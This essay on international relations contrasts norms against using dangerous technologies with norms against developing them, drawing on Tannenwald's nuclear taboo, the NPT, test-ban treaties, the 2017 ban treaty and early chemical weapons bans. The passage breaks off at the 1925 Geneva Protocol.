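# Norms against using a technology and norms against developing it

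## What norms against use and norms against development each forbid

A norm is a shared expectation about what a certain kind of actor should or should not do. A use norm forbids using a dangerous technology but may leave people free to make and keep it. A development norm forbids working to create the technology, even if no one intends to use it.

Weapons give the clearest contrast. At the start of 2026 nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons, almost 86 per cent of them owned by the United States and Russia, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, a survey from a peace research institute in Stockholm. A government that fired one first would break what scholars call the nuclear taboo, yet the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of the nine keep theirs for the time being. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstance to develop, produce, stockpile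 or otherwise acquire or retain" such weapons, as quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). A member that grows a single flask of germs as a weapon therefore breaches the Convention, even if the flask never leaves the laboratory. The older rule on germ weapons was more like the nuclear one, since the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only their use, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office.

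### From the laboratory to the battlefield

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was meant to be a complete ban, so it had to name each forbidden act. Banning only one would have left the others lawful. Article 1, as printed in NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), forbids members to develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, to transfer or receive them, and to use or threaten to use them. By 10 March 2026, 95 states had signed the treaty and 74 had ratified it, none of them nuclear-armed.

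Put in order, with research added at the front, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Someone finds out whether the thing could work | Scientists in universities, state laboratories and firms |
| Development | Engineers turn the finding into a design and prototypes | Firms and laboratories, with a ministry or investors paying |
| Testing | Engineers try out the prototype and correct it | The developers, and the officials who authorise the trial |
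| Production | Factories make it in quantity | Firms, their suppliers and the ministry that places the order |
| Possession | The owner stores, guards and maintains the finished thing | Ministries and armed forces, or a private owner |
| Transfer | The thing, or control over it, passes to someone else | Exporters, licensing officials, allied governments |
| Use | Someone employs it | A commander, on a political leader's orders |

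Actual programmes are less tidy than the table. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The guide to these checks by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2006) uses only three phases: research, then development (including prototype testing), then acquisition (including buying a weapon off the shelf). The ICRC wants arms engineers, military doctors, lawyers and environmental experts all to contribute, so people from several rows of the table take part in the same review. Most states with a review procedure run it through the ministry of defence.

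A ban on development has to separate development from research, and the line is hard to draw. The 2017 treaty does not mention research, but Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* interprets "develop" broadly. It includes relevant research, computer modelling of warheads, tests of key components, and sub-critical tests, which imitate parts of a nuclear explosion without setting off a runaway chain reaction. It also includes the test launch of a missile designed for a nuclear warhead, but not building the submarine that carries the missile, apart from any components designed specifically for launching nuclear weapons.

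Whether a norm against development forbids making something often depends on the maker's purpose. A guidance system can steer a nuclear missile or a conventional one, which makes it dual-use, meaning that it serves both accepted and forbidden ends. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor interprets the treaty as forbidding such a component only when the maker intends it for a nuclear weapon, and applies the same test to plutonium and highly enriched uranium. An intention formed years before any weapon exists leaves investigators much less physical evidence than an attack, which leaves a crater they can photograph.

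### Norm, taboo, stigma and law

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. An academic blog post, Duck of Minerva's *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?* (2019), divides such definitions into a sense of "oughtness", a defined actor, and a specific act that others expect of that actor. A norm against developing a technology therefore nearly always applies to different actors than a norm against using it. The people who must hold back are now scientists or managers, and there may be thousands of them.

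Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the justifications people give, because behaviour alone is inconclusive. Armies leave many weapons unused simply because they are ineffective, and a state can breach a norm that still exists. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence that it recognised an emerging norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain.

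A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people treat breaking it as nearly unthinkable rather than as one option among others. They also expect awful consequences if it is broken, as *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) points out. The nuclear taboo is unusual because, unlike the Hindu taboo on eating beef, for example, it does not wholly stop people from acquiring nuclear weapons or openly preparing to use them, as *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) acknowledges.

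Stigma is a mark of disgrace that people attach to an act, a thing, or those who do or hold it. The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the concept for individuals in the 1960s, and Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applies it to states. On her account, a state is stigmatised only when others label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and then take away the state's status and discriminate against it, so name-calling alone is not enough. The Corruption Perceptions Index labels countries and even affects how much aid they get, but she counts this as full stigmatisation only if they then lose status and face discrimination.

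A legal prohibition is a rule in a binding instrument such as a treaty or a statute. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) complains that policy discussions often use the word "norm" for policy instruments that are not norms, and the confusion is easy to understand, because law, norm and stigma so often come together. They do come apart, though:

- **A taboo without a law.** When Tannenwald wrote in 2005, no treaty explicitly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons. The 2017 treaty does, but it binds none of the states that have them.
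- **A law with little norm behind it.** The protocol that contains Article 36 has more than 170 member states. Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. Low compliance does not prove that a norm is missing, but a duty that most members probably ignore can't have much of one. The United States, which never joined the protocol, does carry out reviews, and says that it does so as a matter of policy.
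- **A stigma without a law.** Divorce once carried a heavy stigma in Western societies, Adler-Nissen notes, including where the law allowed it. Most of that stigma has since gone.
- **A norm without a stigma.** Goffman observed that some norms are ideals of which almost everyone falls short at some stage. Failing to meet them marks nobody out.

Campaigners sometimes seek a legal ban in the hope that stigma will follow. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* acknowledges that the 2017 treaty will not by itself eliminate any nuclear weapons, but it can help to delegitimise them.

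### How stigma is supposed to change conduct

Shame is the most direct way a norm restrains people, but it works only on those who share the norm. An official who thinks it wrong to kill civilians may refuse to consider a weapon that would kill hundreds of thousands of them, even without any outside threat. Tannenwald counts the private moral concerns of decision-makers among her evidence for the nuclear taboo.

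A government that would feel no shame about using a weapon may still hold back because it wants other governments to treat it as respectable. During the 1991 Gulf War, critics of Saddam Hussein used the phrase "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons", which Tannenwald cites as a sign that not using them had become part of what it means to be a civilised state.

Practical losses come next, as partners cancel joint work, investors pull out, and good engineers find jobs elsewhere. Firms and university laboratories are probably more exposed to these losses than armies, which the state funds, so a development norm would have to rely on them more than a use norm does. For example, *Counter-Stigmatization in the Digital Age* (2026), a management study, follows a sex-tech start-up after a large technology trade show withdrew the firm's innovation award.

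Norms against use have their deepest effect on planning. Some American decision-makers once considered it plausible to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield in a limited war, but Tannenwald writes that such uses have become "practically unthinkable policy options". If staff stop preparing an option, a leader is less likely to have it available in a crisis. Even before that happens, treaties can discourage use by adding to the places where a leader would have to defend the decision.

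Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, doubt that the effect of a norm can be told apart from prudence, since a state that fears retaliation would hold back even if it felt no shame. Tannenwald replies that states have also held back against enemies who could not retaliate in kind, though she does not claim that the nuclear taboo explains most of the restraint.

She also writes that a taboo, by directing attention to what it condemns, may shield other things from criticism, as the nuclear taboo may do for conventional weapons. Condemning one stage of a technology can similarly shield another stage. Tannenwald's *The Great Unraveling* discusses the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. By agreeing to stay vulnerable, they also endorsed deterrence, as opposed to use, as the proper role for their nuclear weapons, so the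 condemnation of use had helped to make possession respectable.

### Accepting the mark, denying it or wearing it

States under stigma do not simply absorb it. Adler-Nissen distinguishes three responses and illustrates each with one state.

West Germany accepted the stigma. After the war the Allies occupied the country, and at first they forbade their soldiers to speak even to German children. West German leaders sought acceptance from the states that had condemned Germany, and joined the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and NATO in 1955. From the 1980s the country's elites debated the Nazi past in public and built memorials to its victims. When Poland's prime minister brought up the Polish war dead in a 2007 dispute over EU voting rights, other governments treated Poland as the one behaving badly.

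Austria rejected the stigma that other EU members attached to it in 2000. After the far-right Freedom Party entered its government, the other fourteen members froze bilateral contacts, and Jacques Chirac, the French president, avoided being photographed with the Austrian chancellor. Austrian leaders denied that Austria had violated Europe's democratic values, but they never disputed that Europe had such values or that a state could violate them. Seven months later the fourteen lifted the sanctions with the Freedom Party still in office, and the chancellor called this a great triumph.

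Cuba turned the stigma into a source of pride, which Adler-Nissen calls counter-stigmatisation. It built what she describes as a separate system of honour, in which left-leaning governments in Latin America admired it for defying the United States. By 2009 the United States, which had imposed the stigma, was itself isolated. That year the UN General Assembly condemned the American embargo for the eighteenth year running, by 187 votes to 3.

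On this account, a state's response depends on whether it shares the norm and on what resources it has. Very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming. Adler-Nissen chose the three cases as illustrations because they roughly fit the types, so they don't show how common each response is. Germany was also totally defeated and occupied, so it is hard to tell how much effect the stigma had by itself. A later thesis on Russia and the West, *Stigmatisation in international relations*, includes evasion as a fourth response. *When Stigmatization Fails* examines Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Many states branded Russia an aggressor and imposed sanctions, but it still invaded Ukraine in 2022. The article attributes the failure mainly to weak imposition of the stigma, because it was difficult to keep a committed group of condemning states together and the consequences for Russia were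 too mild. It attributes less of the failure to Russia's own counter-stigmatisation.

None of these states was in trouble over a technology, but a laboratory accused of dangerous work can respond in the same ways. It can stop, it can agree that weapons work is wrong but insist that its own project is medical or defensive, or it can boast about the work. Denial is much easier at the early stages than at the late ones, because dual-use work looks the same whatever its purpose, while a commander who has just fired the weapon can deny little.

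### Reaching back from use to development

Whether a norm against using a technology also forbids developing or possessing it depends partly on what people think is wrong with the technology. Tannenwald finds two moral views throughout the nuclear debate. American military planners have argued since the 1950s that a weapon is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on how it is used. On that view, possession needs no special defence. The anti-nuclear movement holds that the weapon itself is immoral, which easily leads to condemning those who keep it. The Catholic Church has come to condemn possession too. In 1983 the American bishops provisionally accepted holding nuclear weapons for deterrence, but in 2014 a Church policy paper called even that "morally problematic".

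Article 36 attempts the same thing through law by requiring a state to consider, while a weapon is still under study, whether its use would be lawful. This rules out few weapons even when states comply, because a weapon fails the review outright only if every use of it would be unlawful. Even a nuclear weapon might pass, since Tannenwald says that using one against warships at sea or troops in an isolated place would not necessarily violate the laws of war. If only some uses are unlawful, the state must restrict those uses but may keep building the weapon.

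A norm against using a technology can condemn only its use, extend to making and possessing it, or even help people justify making and possessing it. Whether condemnation of use does extend to development is a separate question from whether people can come to condemn development on its own, when nobody has yet used the technology and it has no victims.

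## Nuclear weapons: use condemned, possession tolerated for some

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Few people expected this. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Tannenwald, who quotes him in her book on the nuclear taboo, adds that armies rarely give up a weapon that proved useful in the last war. While leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons, they kept building them, and stockpiles reached nearly 70,000 weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s.

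### What deterrence leaves unexplained

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence. A government considering a first strike expects the enemy to fire back, and nothing it could win would be worth losing its own cities. Tannenwald accepts this as a good explanation of why the two superpowers did not use nuclear weapons against each other after the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons became able to reach the United States.

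Tannenwald doubts that deterrence explains every case in which states refrained from using nuclear weapons. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, the United States had either a monopoly or an overwhelming lead. Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands in 1982 without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them, though neither opponent could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. States without the bomb have also attacked states that have it. Iraq attacked Israel and American forces in 1991, when the United States and Israel had some 20,000 warheads between them by Tannenwald's count. She suggests that such attackers may have relied on the taboo against nuclear use to protect them.

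Tannenwald also has to address explanations for nuclear restraint other than deterrence. Leaders may have lacked enough bombs, aircraft to carry them, or armed forces ready to use them. The great powers may also have become less willing to go to war at all, since they fought no conventional wars against each other during the Cold War. But this does little to explain restraint in the smaller wars they did fight, which provide Tannenwald's main cases.

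### The monopoly years and Korea

There was no taboo against using nuclear weapons in 1945. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and the US Air Force planned to use atomic bombs on enemy cities in future. President Truman was less comfortable, and the day after the attack on Nagasaki he ordered a halt to further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the weapons under a civilian commission and denied the armed forces custody of them.

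American officials also worried that people would compare radiation with poison gas, which the warring armies had not used on the battlefields of the Second World War. The War Department ran a publicity campaign to play down radiation sickness. In 1948 a UN commission made the comparison official by placing atomic, chemical and biological weapons in one category, "weapons of mass destruction". Tannenwald regards this classification as a first step towards stigma, because people had to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional ones before they could condemn nuclear weapons of every size.

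During the Korean War, Truman recoiled from using atomic weapons. Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, had fewer qualms, and his administration seriously considered using them to end the war. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), a review of the research on non-use, reports that many of his officials thought the weapons could halt the Chinese counter-offensive. According to Tannenwald, Eisenhower held back because he worried about how the public would react at home and abroad. In October 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo" from these weapons.

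Dulles's remark is valuable evidence of the taboo because he wanted to be rid of it and so had no reason to invent it. The remark also shows that the norm could restrain people who did not believe in it, as long as they thought that others did. Avoiding bad publicity is ordinary self-interest, as a realist could point out, but the publicity would have been bad only because so many people already thought that using the bomb was wrong.

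The administration then spent several years trying to get nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons. A policy paper of October 1953 called for treating them "as available for use as other munitions". In December 1954, NATO adopted plans to respond to a Soviet conventional attack with small nuclear weapons, even if the Soviets had not used any. Eisenhower told reporters in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Dulles argued in 1957 that new designs need not cause vast destruction.

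The campaign had a financial motive, since small nuclear weapons looked cheaper than large armies, and the backing of the most powerful government in the world, but it still failed. Dulles conceded in May 1957 that world opinion would not accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and feared that other countries would see the United States as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". The following year, Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed his policy of massive retaliation. This episode is probably the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks that norms merely follow the interests of the strong.

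### Vietnam and the Gulf

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using its nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, calls the war one of the strongest tests of the taboo. American forces were willing to be extremely destructive, and in a single three-year campaign they dropped more bombs on Vietnam than had fallen on all of Europe in the Second World War. They had plenty of warheads, and small ones would have been suitable for attacking ports, bridges, airfields and supply lines. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that such strikes might have killed fewer people than the war did. He also recalled that fear of a Russian or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered very little.

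In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that nuclear attacks had a far better chance of stopping a Chinese army than conventional ones. One of their working groups remarked that possible use "is of course why we spend billions to have them". Eisenhower, by then retired, advised Johnson in February 1965 to threaten China with nuclear weapons and to use them if China entered the war. He said the "gentleman's agreement" of the Korean War should not bind the United States. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he could not imagine a case in which he would consider using them, and at meeting after meeting nobody pursued the idea.

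Tannenwald acknowledges that fear of a wider war accounts for some of this. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned in October 1964 that the Soviet Union could not sit by while the United States used nuclear weapons on China. He also expected advocates of nuclear use to argue that Korea set no precedent, because the United States had no battlefield nuclear weapons in 1950.

But officials disagreed throughout the war about the danger of escalation. The Joint Chiefs rated it low. Intelligence analysts thought Chinese or Soviet intervention unlikely unless the United States took a drastic step such as invading North Vietnam in force. Several civilian leaders supported policies that risked war with China. Since many of them accepted the risk of a wider war but still did not want to use nuclear weapons, something other than fear of escalation was probably restraining them. It may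 have been a moral objection or a judgement that the political damage would be too great. Johnson may also have feared escalation more than his generals did.

Fear of retaliation explains less about why nuclear weapons weren't used in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq had none. Tannenwald adds that a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful against Iraqi troops and would not have killed many civilians in the desert. An objection only to killing civilians would therefore have been fairly weak. However, the American-led coalition won within weeks using conventional weapons, so its leaders gave up very little by holding back, and the war was not much of a test of the norm.

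### Asking people whether they would use the bomb

Tannenwald's evidence comes from what leaders said and wrote, but since the early 2010s other researchers have surveyed the public. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran a survey experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical nuclear strike on al-Qaeda. It tested whether people think in terms of consequences, in which case they should favour whichever weapon works better, or hold a taboo, in which case they should reject the nuclear weapon even when it works better.

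The respondents mostly thought about consequences. The three researchers found "relatively little evidence" of a moral constraint, and concluded that norms restrain people only weakly, even where they are supposed to be strongest. Follow-up surveys, which Goddard and Larkin summarise, found much the same for an imagined war with Iran and among the French, British and Israeli publics. People preferred conventional weapons, all else being equal. They supported nuclear weapons when these were more effective, but support fell as expected civilian deaths rose.

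Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery disputed this in 2020. They reran one of the group's experiments, adding questions about norms and international law and varying how they framed the choice. They found that rules against targeting civilians significantly constrained American opinion. Other studies found that support for nuclear use dropped when respondents read about its disadvantages. Survey answers therefore depend quite heavily on what respondents have in mind, and a survey cannot reproduce the months of argument that would come with a real crisis.

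If the more pessimistic surveys are right, they weaken one way the taboo is supposed to work, which is that leaders hold back because voters would be horrified. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a leader's own conscience or the reaction of foreign governments. Reid Pauly studied Cold War war games, in which officials and experts played out crises, and found that participants worried about both retaliation and being seen as warmongers. These participants were closer to the real decision than survey respondents are, though they also knew their choices wouldn't kill anyone.

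The surveys also raise the question of what the norm prohibits. Goddard and Larkin distinguish a taboo, which makes any nuclear use wrong, from a rule against killing civilians, which makes nuclear use wrong because of its usual effects. The difference matters more as weapons become more accurate. Hitting a remote bunker with an accurate, low-yield warhead would still break the taboo but might not break the rule about civilians. The review criticises both sides of the debate for treating norms as fixed barriers. Governments argue about what norms mean, and a government that wanted to use an accurate nuclear weapon could present it as the humane choice. Dulles tried a version of this argument for much cruder weapons in 1957, without success.

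### Why the taboo left the arsenals alone

Truman did more than any other early leader to set nuclear weapons apart from ordinary ones, but he also began an immense build-up of the US nuclear arsenal. These policies were compatible because the taboo forbids only first use, not retaliation, and a government can't threaten to retaliate with a weapon it doesn't have.

By the early 1960s, the accepted view in Washington was that nuclear weapons were for deterrence, and that deterrence meant nobody would use them. Kennedy's administration looked for conventional alternatives for fighting. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use by joining an agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no nuclear weapons. Each step limited when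 the weapons could be used without reducing the stockpile.

How large a stockpile deterrence requires depends on how deterrence works. Goddard and Larkin complain that researchers run together two mechanisms, the cost of retaliation and its credibility. A simple calculation separates them. An attacker who stands to gain G, and who faces retaliation that would do damage D with probability p, should hold back if

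p × D > G

If an attacker would gain 10 units and retaliation would do 10,000 units of damage, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand is enough to deter the attack. Bundy concluded that nuclear weapons deter merely by existing. On this view the taboo on use doesn't weaken deterrence, because a state can treat use as very nearly unthinkable and still deter others.

Other strategists worry that an enemy may dismiss a threat to commit mutual suicide, so the holder has to prove that it would fire. It does this by writing detailed plans, training crews and building smaller weapons that a leader might plausibly use. NATO's 1954 policy went further and threatened first use, which the taboo condemns, so the United States voted against UN resolutions that declared nuclear use illegal. In 1996 the World Court found use generally unlawful but could not decide about extreme self-defence, when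 a state's survival is at stake, and planners can justify a great many weapons under that possible exception.

Both schools therefore need the arsenal, which has also helped the taboo. Mutual vulnerability gave the superpowers a selfish reason to avoid first use, and each year without it made non-use look more like a rule. The taboo also made possession easier to defend, since the owner could say that it never meant to fire the weapons. A US Army captain's thesis, Preczewski's *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy*, finds that norms influence American policy on possession, but not necessarily in the same way as policy on use.

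### Where "manufacture" begins

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a model for some proposed AI treaties, forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons, rather than from using them. Members without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty exempts the five states that had exploded one before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

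The treaty does not define "manufacture". On the narrowest reading, a state breaks its promise only when it physically builds a weapon or parts of one, so it could design a bomb, model the explosion on a computer and stockpile the material without breaching the treaty. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, gave the Senate a broader interpretation in July 1968. He said that building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would producing components that could only be relevant to a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under inspection would not. For activities in between, he said that facts indicating the purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach.

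The two readings give different answers about Iran. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. The apparent aim of this work counts against Iran on Foster's reading, but on the narrow reading Iran had manufactured nothing. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful, so it denies that it was making the bomb and does not defend making one.

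Iran was also at the centre of the treaty's 2026 review conference. Diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks, but on 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they could not agree on a final document. He said a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). "Seek" and "develop" cover earlier stages than "manufacture", the word used in the treaty. Diplomats who spoke anonymously said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

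This was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement, after failures in 2015 and 2022 over other disputes. Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime". Members still expressed general support for the treaty, and no one at the conference appears to have argued that more states should have the bomb. The dispute was over which states were doing the condemning. Iran and several other states stressed that two nuclear-armed states had attacked one that had no nuclear weapons. When a norm exempts some of the states that enforce it, a state accused of breaking it can respond by pointing to the conduct of the exempt states.

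### Stopping the tests

A ban on testing restricts one step of development. Without tests, a state would find it much harder to trust a new, more complicated weapon, such as a hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile. The ban cannot prevent a state from building a simple bomb, since the United States dropped the Hiroshima weapon without testing that design. States that have already tested can keep their existing weapons.

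The movement for a ban arose in the 1950s, mainly because of fallout. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Protests spread after a large American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Some protesters sailed into the testing zones, and Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, broadcast radio appeals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their tests in 1958 and agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. Tannenwald writes that no one had banned the testing of a weapon before.

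Campaigners against developing a technology usually have to talk about harm that has not happened yet, but campaigners against nuclear testing could point to milk contaminated by fallout. Testing was a stage of development that injured people by itself, and foreign instruments could detect it. The 1963 treaty addressed the fallout but allowed underground tests, which continued for decades. The norm was tied more closely to the visible harm from testing than to the weapons themselves.

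The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would close that gap if it entered into force. It bans every nuclear explosion, which the five powers that the NPT exempts take to mean any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction. By 1996, states had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American. The treaty now has 188 signatures, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the ban. It has 179 ratifications, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It has not entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Russian officials blame the United States, which signed but never ratified, although Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023.

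The norm against nuclear testing has been more successful than the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the three had signed the treaty. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. As of October 2026, no state was openly violating the ban.

The restraint has nevertheless looked shakier since late 2025, when President Trump ordered his defence department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. Some feared a return to explosive tests, while others thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy, not the defence department, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without explosions.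 Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. It has also accused Russia of very low-yield tests.

No one has independently confirmed the accusations. The treaty's monitoring network recorded a seismic event near the Chinese site on the day in question, but the data are inconclusive. The Arms Control Association says that a very small nuclear explosion may escape detection or look like a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Short-notice site inspections could settle some of these cases, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA, the American agency responsible for the warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the country's ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

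With the phrase "on an equal basis", Trump justified American testing as a response to someone else's breach. By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, that justification is evidence that the norm still exists. It also shows how suspicion alone could make a norm collapse. A government that believes another is secretly cheating can resume testing and still claim to respect the rule. Governments would then keep endorsing the norm even though it restrained very little of what they did.

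Self-interest also discourages the United States from testing nuclear weapons, so the norm's own effect is hard to measure. Experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States already has data from more than a thousand explosions, which gives it good reason to want everyone to stop testing.

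### A treaty aimed at the holders

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons drops the NPT's exemption and makes no allowance for deterrence. The text had the support of 122 states. Its supporters knew the nuclear-armed states would not take part, but they wanted a standard by which the rest of the world could condemn those states for having the weapons at all.

They had some grounds for thinking that this could work, because the original taboo on use also developed against the wishes of the United States. According to Tannenwald, protest movements, governments without nuclear weapons and the UN built much of that taboo over about fifteen years. The Soviet Union helped by promoting bans on use, partly to discredit the American arsenal. The ban treaty has no comparable sponsor, because every nuclear power has an arsenal to protect.

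At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Deterrence was the right target, because as long as people accept it, condemning use gives a government a reason to keep its weapons. If people came to reject deterrence, the same condemnation would be a reason to give the weapons up. The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, a country that dismantled its own bombs, said that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever and never using them "defies credibility". Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, denied that anyone could responsibly manage "a genocidal capability".

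By then more than half of the world's countries had signed or joined the treaty, according to *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), a UN news report reprinted by allAfrica. The treaty has closed a legal gap for its members and led to some practical cooperation. The conference agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

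The treaty has not changed the behaviour of nuclear-armed states, which are modernising their weapons. The president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that he expected the world's stockpile to grow. The treaty's members said in their declaration that they were alarmed by states' growing reliance on deterrence. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, leaving those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

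There is also little sign of stigma in Adler-Nissen's full sense, which requires a loss of status as well as a label. The five states that the NPT exempts are still the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It may be too early to judge, since the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force only since 2021, and the taboo on use took fifteen years to form and would have looked like a failure after five. But the campaign against possession asks governments to give up weapons they believe they rely on every day, while the campaign against use asked them to give up an option they seldom wanted to exercise.

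## Chemical weapons: a ban on use in 1925, a ban on development in 1993

Governments have applied both kinds of norm to poison gas. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only its use in war, so for about seventy years states could lawfully make and store it without limit. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned making and holding it as well. The two treaties offer something closer to a before-and-after comparison than anything in the nuclear case, although much else changed between the two dates.

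### A ban that came before the weapon

The first ban on gas came in 1899, at the International Peace Conference in The Hague. The signatories of its *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed "to abstain from the use of projectiles" whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army yet had such a shell, so the declaration was a pre-emptive ban, meaning one that states agree to before anyone has fielded or used the technology. McCauley and Payne (2010), in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, call this extraordinary, because the people who denounce a new weapon are usually its victims or competitors who lack it.

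According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much. The ban placed no limit on research or manufacture, applied only in wars between signatories, and lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined either side. Letters published by the UK Foreign Office (1907) show that Britain did not sign up until August 1907.

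In 1915 German troops opened cylinders of chlorine in their trenches and let the wind carry the gas towards the enemy. The declaration's wording covered projectiles, so it arguably did not ban releasing gas from cylinders. Germany also defended gas itself, arguing that it was no more cruel than blowing soldiers to bits with artillery. France, Britain and the United States used gas too, and the warring armies released about 100,000 tons of it. McCauley and Payne estimate that it injured about 1.3 million people and killed more than 90,000.

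The declaration did not restrain the use of gas in the First World War. Price and Tannenwald nevertheless think the later bans probably depended on it. States find it easier to repeat a promise than to make a new one, even when they have just broken it, and diplomats in the 1920s could say that they were only reaffirming an old rule.

### What the Geneva Protocol left lawful

Supporters of gas did the most to put it back on the diplomatic agenda. In the United States and Britain after the war, the chemical industry wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed in peacetime. Both campaigned with wildly exaggerated accounts of what the next gas war would be like. Opponents of gas gave similar accounts, so nobody contradicted them, and the frightened public began to demand a ban.

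At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. The other delegates agreed, partly because the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for chemical warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

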